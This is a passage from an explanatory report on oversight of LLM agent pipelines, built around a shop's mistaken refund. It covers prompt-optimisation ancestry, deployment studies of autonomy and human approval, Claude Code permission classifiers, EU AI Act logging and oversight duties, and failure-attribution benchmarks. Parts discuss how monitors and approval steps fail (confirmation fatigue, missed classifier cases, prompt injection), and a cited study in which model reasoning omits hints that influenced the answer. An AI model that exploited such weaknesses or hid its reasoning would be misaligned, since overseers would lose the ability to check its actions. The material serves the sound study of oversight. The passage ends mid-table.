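GEPA records the parent of every candidate, so the shop can trace the final prompt back through its earlier versions to find the rewrite that introduced the sentence about redundant lookups. If the shop also saved the material for each rewrite, it can see which complaints the proposing model read, what feedback came with them and how the scores changed. It might find that the sentence first appeared after three escalated cases that all scored 0, which would suggest that the metric led to the sentence.

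GEPA can also merge two candidates that improved different components. The new candidate then has two parents, but the record can still show which parent supplied each component's prompt. Whole harnesses can be traced in a similar way. In *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026), each specialised harness is a subclass, a piece of code that inherits from a parent and defines only the differences. The code therefore shows which harness each one was derived from, and a change for one group of tasks doesn't alter the parent.

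An ancestry record doesn't show that a particular sentence helped. GEPA accepts or rejects a rewrite as a whole, on the basis of very few tasks. Suppose a rewrite has no effect, and every run before and after it has a 50% chance of success. With three tasks, the new prompt would still score higher with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1^2 + 3^2 + 3^2 + 1^2}{64}\right) \approx 0.34,$$

where the fraction inside the brackets is the chance of a tie. About a third of useless rewrites would therefore enter the pool. The validation scores make them less likely to become parents, but a useless sentence can also survive because it arrived together with a useful one, and every descendant may then inherit it. To find out whether the sentence about lookups affects refunds, the shop has to remove it and rerun the pipeline.

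The record also can't show why the proposing model wrote that sentence. Given the same logs, it might have written "Look up the order once, then decide", which would also have reduced the number of tool calls. The choice came from the proposing model's weights, and a different model might have chosen differently. So even if the shop knows everything about the model that issues refunds, part of the cause of that model's decisions may lie in another model, which never handled customer requests and which the shop may no longer use.

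Some influences on a prompt don't appear in the record of the prompts it came from. When Lemos and colleagues tried to optimise a detector for attempts to get around a model's safety rules, the content filter of their hosting service, Microsoft's Azure, blocked most of the requests, so they optimised only the examples and left the instruction unchanged. A list of the prompts that the optimiser tried wouldn't show that another company's filter had ruled out others.

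The shop can test its explanation by changing the metric. Suppose a case earns 1 point if the pipeline refunds a parcel without a delivery record or escalates one that the records show as delivered, and 0 otherwise, with the same deduction for extra tool calls. The prompt that checks every order now scores 0.9, and the one that refunds everyone scores $19/30 \approx 0.63$. The shop should run the optimiser several times with each metric, because the search involves chance. If sentences that discourage lookups keep appearing under the old metric but rarely appear under the new one, the shop has traced them to the metric, which one of its employees chose. If they appear about equally often under both, the shop should next vary the starting prompt and the proposing model.

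## How much deployed systems leave to the model, and who can step in

A model can write another model's instructions, but companies rarely rely on this in deployed systems. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked developers how they write prompts for deployed agents. In the 53 systems for which developers answered, people wrote 79% of the prompts, often with a model's help, and only 9% of the systems used an optimiser such as DSPy. Experiments on what a model can decide are therefore a poor guide to how much designers leave to it in practice.

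The usual word for this freedom is autonomy, which Reid and colleagues define as the degree to which an agent can decide on actions and carry them out independently. Autonomy is separate from capability, since a developer can put a very capable model into a pipeline that lets it do almost nothing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of better models. If so, the level of autonomy is another design choice that could account for an unchecked refund.

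### What to count

Researchers have measured autonomy in several ways, and each one misses something.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Whether the designers or the model choose the next step | How much the model decides inside a step |
| Steps before a person intervenes | Actions in a row without a person | What the actions do: reading a file and deleting it each count as one |
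| Share of decisions | How many choices came from the model and how many from the user | How much each choice matters |
| Running time | Minutes from an instruction until the system stops | How much gets done, since a faster model does more per minute |
| Path to an external action | Whether the model's output can send an email or move money without a check | How often this happens, and whether the check would catch an error |

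The refund pipeline would look tightly controlled on some of these measures because it ran for a few seconds, took one or two steps and replied to the person who had set the goal. But it paid out 180 euros without any review, which only the last measure would show. A coding agent that works for 40 minutes on a copy of a program looks far more autonomous by running time, although an engineer may review all its changes before anyone uses them.

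### Short runs in a planned order

Pan and colleagues gathered their evidence between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six with pilots that served real users. They also received 306 responses to an online survey and kept the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use.

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One of these systems, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatments, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model works through each task on its own but can't change the overall goals. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests. The teams set limits partly through prompts, so some of these sequences may be instructions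 to the model that code doesn't enforce.

Sixty survey responses covered how many steps an agent takes before a person has to intervene. Agents took fewer than 10 steps in 68% of the systems and fewer than five in 47%. Research prototypes ran considerably longer. In the interviews, developers said they kept runs short because the problem was complex, the model's plans were unpredictable and each step took time.

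With 60 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points around the 68%. This sample wasn't random, because the interviews began with the researchers' professional contacts and the survey went out through conferences, an online course and social media. The developers also described their own systems, which nobody inspected. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The evidence is more useful for understanding why careful teams restrict their agents than for estimating how many teams do.

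### Where the model's output goes

Even a pipeline with only three steps in a fixed order can send a model's mistakes straight to customers. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, looked for this in 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which people build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. Each template is a file that lists the boxes, called nodes, and the connections between them, so a program can trace where a model's output may go without running the automation.

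The program started at each language-model node and followed the connections for up to six steps. It looked for a node that could affect an external service, such as by sending a message or writing to a database, and recorded what was in between.

| What the program found | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Output reaches an external action through logic, such as a condition or parser | 2,509 | 41.80% |
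| Output reaches an external action directly | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an external action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| A person has to approve before an external action | 167 | 2.78% |
| No traceable model node | 372 | 6.20% |

Of the 4,268 workflows with a path to an external action, only 3.9% therefore had a detected human approval step.

The program gave each workflow a single label, ranking human approval above logic and logic above a direct path. A workflow with one approved path and three unapproved ones would count as approved. The 2.78% therefore covers workflows in which the program found human approval on at least one path, not only those in which a person approves every action, and more than 26.52% may contain at least one direct path. The program probably missed some approval steps, because it required explicit signs such as the phrase "wait for approval" and ignored vaguer words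 like "review". Tang and colleagues checked 200 workflows by hand and found that the program had traced their paths correctly.

The largest category sounds safer than it is, because a parser that only tidies up the model's text counts as logic even though it can't check whether the text is true. In one template, Claude extracts the vendor and the amounts from the scanned text of an invoice. Code then repairs the formatting, looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database of earlier invoices, and ambiguous cases go to a person on Slack. None of the code checks the extracted amounts against the original document, so a plausible misreading could get through.

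These files show how people designed their workflows, not how the workflows run. Many public templates are tutorials or demonstrations, and a business that copies one may add an approval step before using it. The category of external actions is also broad. In one template, a model writes email replies that are saved as drafts, which a person can still edit or delete. Tang and colleagues point out that such a workflow preserves human control, while one that sends replies automatically does not.

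### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, by about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take or what would count as finished. Execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

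On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around 10 actions per prompt, sometimes more than 100. It took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Claude also took more actions per prompt for users with more expertise in the task, about 12 for experts and five for novices.

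The 70% measures where ideas came from, not who had the power to make the final decision. Suppose a user writes "fix the bug, but don't touch the database". The classifier would credit this restriction to the user, but unless a permission rule blocks changes to the database, the model still decides whether to follow it. The percentages also count choosing a file name the same as choosing to delete customer records.

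*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), an earlier study by Anthropic, looked at time and supervision. Half of all turns in Claude Code, measured from when Claude starts work until it stops, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from at most 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. These figures are not comparable with the "time horizons" of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person.

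The same study examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. People were involved in 67% of calls on complex work, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

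Anthropic's own models classified the data in both studies, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it to check the results. When Anthropic validated the February study, it found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The figures for human involvement are therefore upper bounds on the involvement visible in the data. They may also miss some oversight, because a customer's employees can review an agent's work later, outside the text that Anthropic receives. The June study checked some of its classifications against automatic records, such as whether a session had changed any code. It left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and where one would expect people to make the fewest decisions.

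### Why the figures fit together

These results seem to conflict. Most of the interviewed companies fix the order of tasks, but Claude makes most of the execution decisions in a coding session. An approval step was detected in only 2.78% of n8n templates, while about 73% of tool calls seem to involve a person.

Separating planning from execution resolves the first conflict. The insurance pipeline has a fixed sequence of tasks, but the model decides how to carry out each one. Similarly, a Claude Code user tends to choose the task and leave the commands to the model. In both cases people decide most of the high-level plan, either when they build the pipeline or during the Claude Code session.

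The second conflict comes partly from different definitions of human involvement. Tang and colleagues looked for a person who must approve an action before it happens, while Anthropic's classifier checked for any sign of a person guiding the work. If a customer writes to the shop and the pipeline immediately refunds the money, the classifier might well count the customer as a person in the loop, but Tang and colleagues' program would not, because nobody had to approve the refund.

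The unit matters as well. Let $h_i = 1$ if a person supervises system $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $n_i$ be the number of tool calls it makes. The share of supervision is then

$$\text{by system: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i \qquad\qquad \text{by tool call: } \frac{\sum_i n_i h_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

Suppose nine small workflows each make one tool call without supervision, and one coding agent makes 91 calls while a developer watches. Then 10% of the systems are supervised, but 91% of the tool calls are. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's data, and a single coding task can involve a long series of file edits, so coding agents have a large effect on the 73% figure.

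A small share of irreversible actions is also consistent with output being able to reach an external service in 68% of n8n templates, because some external actions, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet, are easy to undo. But 0.8% of nearly a million calls is still about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the percentage doesn't measure how much harm each could do.

None of the four studies measured how often the people involved would have noticed a mistake. None drew a random sample of deployed systems either, so the share of all pipelines that act without a check is unknown.

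### Permissions and approval

A permission rule, set before a run begins, limits what the system can do. One team in the interviews by Pan and colleagues gave its agent read-only access to a company's live systems, so the agent writes bug reports and engineers decide what to change. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the employee who uses it. Such rules can also prevent useful work. If the shop capped automatic refunds at 50 euros, the cap would have blocked the coffee machine refund, but it would also block a justified refund for a lost coffee machine.

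Requiring approval leaves an action possible but makes the harness wait for a person before carrying it out. By default, Claude Code asks before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In an n8n template that Tang and colleagues describe, a model improves a submitted text and the workflow sends the result to a reviewer by Slack or email. If the reviewer approves, the workflow publishes the text. If the reviewer rejects it, the workflow moves to a separate step, and if nobody answers in time, it alerts a manager. Without a rule for unanswered requests, the run could wait indefinitely, or a careless default could treat silence as consent.

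Many systems have time to wait for a person, since 66% of the 53 surveyed systems with an answer could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. Human attention is scarcer than time. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways agent systems can fail. If an employee can review 20 refunds an hour and the pipeline proposes 30, the queue grows by 10 every hour until the employee starts to skim.

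Users approve 93% of permission requests in Claude Code, a figure that Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses. This rate alone doesn't show how carefully they review requests, because a careful user would also approve 93% if that share of the proposed actions were harmless. A researcher would need to know how many of the approved actions users should have refused. But the rate does mean that most requests interrupt users unnecessarily, and people who keep clicking "yes" may well stop reading. In August 2026, Willison called this "confirmation fatigue" and doubted that an "OK" every few steps leads to safe behaviour.

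Even an attentive person can miss the model's mistakes, because the harness also determines what that person sees. Of the parcels in the shop's 30 complaints, 20 were lost and 10 arrived. An employee spends three minutes on each refund, or 90 minutes in all. If the approval screen shows only the model's summary, which omits the delivery status, the employee has no good reason to refuse any refund, and the shop pays out 1,800 euros for the 10 parcels that arrived. If the screen also shows the carrier's record, the employee can hold back refunds for the 11 parcels marked "delivered". That stops all 10 unjustified payments and delays one justified payment. The shop could also use code to check the delivery status and send the employee only those 11 refunds, which would take 33 minutes to review.

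Human approval also changes how a decision is attributed. If the employee approves the coffee machine refund, both the model and the employee could have prevented it. But if the screen hid the delivery status, blaming the employee would overlook the design choice that made the error hard to see.

### Interruptions, questions and automatic checks

Many experienced users stop approving each action. In Anthropic's February study, new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

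Anthropic interprets this as a change in method, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The default setting also pushes beginners towards approving each action, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start. An interruption also doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), while 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

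Interrupting a system can only prevent actions it has not yet taken, and someone has to be watching. This works fairly well for a developer who sees Claude start to edit the wrong file, since the developer can restore the old version. It would not have helped the shop, where the payment followed the complaint within seconds and no employee was watching.

The model can also stop on its own to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of the stops offered the user a choice between approaches, while 11% sought approval or confirmation before an action. Rare, well-timed questions are little burden to the user, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

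A clarifying question is an output of the model, so this safeguard depends on the component it is supposed to limit. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. If the shop's model has learned to treat a complaint as clear enough to act on, it won't produce a question, and the cause may lie in its weights.

An automatic check runs before an action and needs no person. It can be a rule in code, such as "no refund before a lookup", or another learned model. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that reviews each tool call for potentially destructive actions, such as deleting many files, before the call runs. Anthropic presents it as a compromise between asking about every change and skipping permission checks. Willison agrees that this is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases under discussion. He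 worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

Each extra check takes computing time and can block harmless work. A rule catches only what its writer foresaw. A classifier covers more kinds of action, but an investigator then has a second set of weights to explain. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combine automatic checks with human review. A model scores its confidence in each answer, and the system sends the low-scoring answers to experts. The experts also review a random sample of the high-scoring answers, which can reveal errors that the model missed.

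Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters, rather than require approval of every action. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the argument has some force for coding, where users can test and undo the results. It is weaker for payments, because stopping the agent doesn't reverse a refund, so the check has to happen before the refund is issued.

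### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act leaves most of this choice to the people who build and use a system. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some uses in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. The shop's refund pipeline would probably fall outside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, who develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both.

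The people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure

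Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. For other high-risk systems, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The article gives no scale for autonomy, so a provider who counted steps could judge a short pipeline harmless, while one who traced its outputs to a payment might add an approval step.

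The duty does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts these delays at 16 and 12 months. The law did not change the wording of Article 14, since the official text on EUR-Lex contains no amendments between those to Articles 11 and 17.

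Halting "in a safe state" can take more than ending the program. Suppose an employee presses the stop button just after the refund pipeline has sent the money but before the harness has added the payment to the history. When the pipeline restarts, the model's context shows an unresolved complaint and no refund, so the model may pay the customer again. To prevent this, the code has to finish recording the payment before it halts, or check with the payment company before it tries again.

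## What logs record, and how the step that went wrong is found

When the refund pipeline fails to record a payment, it also leaves a gap in the evidence for anyone who later investigates the run. The stored record of a run is its execution log. A good log preserves what each component received and produced, but someone still has to work out which step caused the bad outcome. Models can help, but even in the best results from 2026, they miss the right step in about half of short runs and most long ones.

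### One step of the refund in a log

Suppose the shop logs every model call. A shortened record of Wednesday's refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "run_id": "complaint-2207",
  "step": 1,
  "model_version": "shop-model-2026-08-14",
  "settings": {"temperature": 0.7},
  "context": {
    "system_prompt": "version 31",
    "tool_schemas": "version 12",
    "summary": "Order details retrieved. Coffee machine, 180 euros,
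                shipped last week. Billing address corrected.",
    "complaint": "My coffee machine never arrived."
  },
  "output": "The parcel seems to be lost. Requesting a refund.",
  "tool_call": {"name": "issue_refund",
                "arguments": {"order_id": "C-5518", "amount": 180}},
  "result": {"status": "success", "paid": 180},
  "approval": {"required": false, "rule": "from 200 euros"}
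}
```

In the notation of the first section, the context is $c_t$, the output and tool call together are $a_t$, and the result is $o_t$.

The shop can use these fields to rule out causes. The context shows that the model never received the delivery status, so the model can't have ignored it. The approval field shows that no employee saw the refund, because the amount was below the threshold. If the shop keeps old versions, it can use the version numbers to look up the exact wording of the prompt and the tool descriptions. Storing the full assembled text would be safer, because a bug in the code that builds the context could leave out part of the prompt.

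Real logs often lack some of these fields. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the development records of 30 popular open-source agents. A model sorted the records, and people checked its work. The three most frequent sources of harness flaws were logging, tool interfaces and the control of the run, and 29 of the 30 agents had flaws in these areas. In a typical logging flaw, the log doesn't connect an outcome to the request, error or change of state behind it.

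Leaving out the context, meaning the text each agent received, is a particularly serious omission. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, several of the same researchers (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 logs of failed runs that contained only what each agent wrote. They judged that a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of the failure in at least 21% of them. Recording the missing text isn't technically difficult. To collect their own logs, the researchers placed a small program between the agents and the model provider that copied every request and response without changing the agents.

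A model's choices can also vary by chance between runs from the same context. If the shop's model issues a refund in 70% of such runs, one rerun that ends in a lookup doesn't show that anything has been fixed. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers must control, replay or at least log the random elements of a run to reproduce a failure, and that current testing tools give them little help with this. A long run can also exceed 100,000 tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the failure.

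### A common format and a legal duty

Harnesses name and arrange their log fields differently, so an analysis tool written for one may not work with another. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is meant to solve this problem. According to Huo and colleagues, it defines common conventions for model calls and agents across frameworks, and companies have begun to adopt them.

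An OpenTelemetry record is a tree of spans, each describing one timed operation. The refund would have a span for the whole run, with one span inside it for the model call and another for `issue_refund`. Standard attributes record the type of operation, the tool, the number of tokens, the model the harness requested and the model that answered. A difference between the last two could reveal that a provider has replaced a model, if the provider reports the new name.

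The 2025 versions of the conventions make it optional to record the text of prompts, outputs and tool results, because that text can be very long and may contain personal data. A pipeline can therefore follow the conventions without storing the context, which in the refund case is the only field that shows the delivery status was missing.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation.

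Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it doesn't mention prompts, contexts or model versions, so the provider has to decide which events are relevant. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs for at least six months, but a sentence in a prompt may be older than that, so the logs may not go back to when it was added. Article 12 will start to apply on the same dates as the human oversight duty.

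### What written reasoning is worth

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and a log can store it as part of the output. If $r$ is the reasoning and $a$ the action, then

$$p_\theta(r, a \mid c) = p_\theta(r \mid c) \cdot p_\theta(a \mid c, r).$$

The action depends on the reasoning, because the model writes the reasoning first. But the last factor also contains the context $c$, so the context can affect the action in ways that don't appear in the reasoning.

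Researchers at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates for current models may differ.

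Written reasoning is therefore more useful for suggesting a cause than for excluding one. Suppose the model's reasoning before the refund reads "The order details have already been retrieved, so the parcel must be lost". This suggests that the summary caused the mistake, which the shop can check by restoring the delivery status and running the step again. But the description of `issue_refund` may also have influenced the choice, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. Chen and colleagues point out that a log can contain plenty of intermediate reasoning and still leave the cause unclear, because it doesn't show what information the model had when it decided.

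### Two definitions of the decisive step

Failure attribution means finding the component and the step responsible for a failed run. The step at which a failure becomes visible is often a poor candidate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book on operating coding agents (2026), warns that blaming the last visible error confuses detecting a failure with causing it. A weak attribution method can lead to the wrong explanation even when the log is complete.

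The most widely used definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. If there are several such mistakes, they choose the earliest:

$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the failed run, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

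Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}$$

They chose this definition because many systems contain components meant to catch errors. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to verify it but doesn't, they attribute the failure to the verifier.

The step that went wrong can differ between the two definitions, even in the same run. Suppose the shop adds a model instructed to compare every proposed refund with the carrier's record. Code pays every refund that model approves.

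| Step | What happened | Would correcting it have prevented the refund? | Could the run still have ended well afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model summarises Tuesday's session and drops the status "delivered" | Yes | Yes, if the model looks up the order or the checker does its job |
| 2 | The model proposes a refund without a lookup | Yes | Yes, if the checker does its job |
| 3 | The checker approves the refund without opening the carrier's record | Yes | No |
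| 4 | Code pays 180 euros | No mistake here, since the code worked as written | No |

The step that went wrong is step 1 by Zhang and colleagues' definition and step 3 by Chen and colleagues'. The first definition would lead the shop to repair the instruction for summaries, and the second would lead it to repair the checker. The shop would probably want to repair both, because a better summary would help every component that reads it, and a better checker would also stop unjustified refunds unrelated to summaries.

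Each definition also assumes that outcomes are more predictable than they are with a language model. With a corrected summary, the model might escalate the case in 95 of 100 reruns and still pay in the other five, so it isn't clear whether the correction "would have" prevented the failure. If a checker catches such an error once in a thousand times, success is still technically possible, so an investigator has to decide how likely a continuation must be to count as feasible.

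Sometimes correcting a single step wouldn't prevent the failure. Suppose the summary drops the delivery status and `lookup_order` also wrongly reports the parcel as lost. If either error would be enough to make the model issue the refund, correcting only one doesn't prevent it. In such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

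### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to test whether models can find the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

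Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step by reading the logs. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. They didn't rerun the systems with the mistakes corrected, so the labels are judgements about what a correction would have done.

The researchers then gave the job to GPT-4o in three ways:

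- **Whole log at once.** The model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step that it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains. A log of 100 steps takes about seven such decisions.

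The reported accuracy is 53.5% for finding the agent at fault and 14.2% for finding the step that went wrong. Each figure is an average over four test settings, and the two come from different methods. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent, probably because the model could compare all the agents' behaviour, but it found the right step only about 9% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Reading step by step was best for finding the step.

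Step accuracy fell as logs got longer, and was close to zero for runs of 93 steps or more. The methods were more useful for counting failures across many runs. On the Magentic-One logs, all three methods identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, although they were often wrong about individual runs. A shop with hundreds of bad refunds could therefore learn which component to examine first, even if it couldn't trust the explanation of any particular refund.

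### Results from 2026

More recent methods do considerably better on the same benchmark. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe EMFA, which starts at the visible failure and works backwards:

1. Find the step where the failure became visible.
2. Work out which later steps used information from which earlier ones.
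3. Trace the faulty information back to where it entered the run, and separately look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
4. Select up to four candidate steps.
5. Have a model judge, for each candidate, whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure.

The newest general-purpose models reach similar results without these extra methods. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several of them to find the failing step. The first five rows of the table show results without access to the correct answer to the original question.

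| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, binary search | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% |
| GPT-4o with EMFA | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
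| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The last three rows aren't strictly comparable with the others. Their percentages are based on 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log changes a score by 3.6 points. The ranking of these three models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between their accuracy in naming the agent and in naming the step is too large to be. For 46% of the long logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent but the wrong step.

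EMFA also did worse with newer open models than with GPT-4o. On short logs, its step accuracy was about 40% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-4.7 or Qwen3.5-397B, so some of its gain may depend on how well its prompts and rules suit one model. It includes rules for deciding which agent is responsible, for example when one writes a bad plan and another carries it out. These rules could help it agree with the experts' labels without making it better at predicting what a correction would do.

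Scores can be much higher when researchers insert the errors themselves. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the words and word fragments in each step. It found 90.9% of the faulty steps across 6,257 failures with inserted errors, too many for chance to explain the score, but only 27.1% in runs that had failed on their own. Inserted errors may be easier to recognise from their wording than natural ones, such as a summary that reads well but omits one field.

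### What complete logs and activations add

Chen and colleagues tested the value of fuller logs with TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems. Its logs include the full context of every model call, along with metadata such as the agents' configuration and the system's design and code. The model investigating each failure had the correct answer to the original task and could search these logs. In one version, it could also rerun the system from a suspicious step.

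| Available to the investigating model | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and contexts | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything, with reruns | 67% | 33% |

Complete logs raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points for identifying the agent at fault and 13 for identifying the step. Chen and colleagues report these as gains of 22% and 76%, relative to the low starting values. Even with complete logs, the model missed the labelled step in about 70% of runs. Adding reruns raised accuracy by another 3 points, or about seven runs.

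The labels are somewhat uncertain. Before discussion, the experts' agreement on which step went wrong was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on which agent was responsible was higher, at 0.72. Some of the model's "errors" may therefore be reasonable interpretations of an ambiguous run.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The model located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad early plan often looks reasonable until a later search fails, and by then the log contains many problems that are easier to see. Tuesday's summary in the refund pipeline would present the same difficulty.

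Models may recognise the failing step without naming it. Zheng and colleagues investigated this in seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probe scored how likely each step in a log was to be the labelled failing step, and the researchers took the step with the highest score.

The probes found the step that went wrong in 37% to 48% of short logs, depending on the model, while the best prompt found it in 11% to 24%. On long logs, the probes found it in 18% to 29% and the best prompt in 4% to 18%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information about the failure than appears in their answers, and call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

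That conclusion goes somewhat further than the comparison supports. The researchers trained the probes, but not the prompted models, on labelled logs, so the probes may partly have learned which kinds of step the experts tended to label. *RecordRoute* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, because its classifier uses only text, not model activations, and also beat three prompted open models on natural failures.

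Zheng and colleagues also identified parts of each model whose attention often fell on the failing step, and strengthened the influence of those parts on the ones that write the answer. This beat the best prompt for every model, reaching 22% to 38% on short logs. So the models seem to contain some usable information that doesn't normally reach their answers, although the researchers again needed labelled logs to choose which parts to connect.

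### From a step to something the shop can change

Even if the investigation correctly identifies Tuesday's summary as the decisive step, the shop still doesn't know what to change. The cause could be the summary instruction, the token limit or something the summarising model learned. The log records the text and settings in use at the time, but it doesn't show which of them mattered.

Naming the kind of failure first can help. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a list of 14 failure modes called MAST. *Dittany* (2026), a paper on repairing multi-agent systems, describes MAST's three groups as covering system design, alignment between agents, and verification and termination.

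| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
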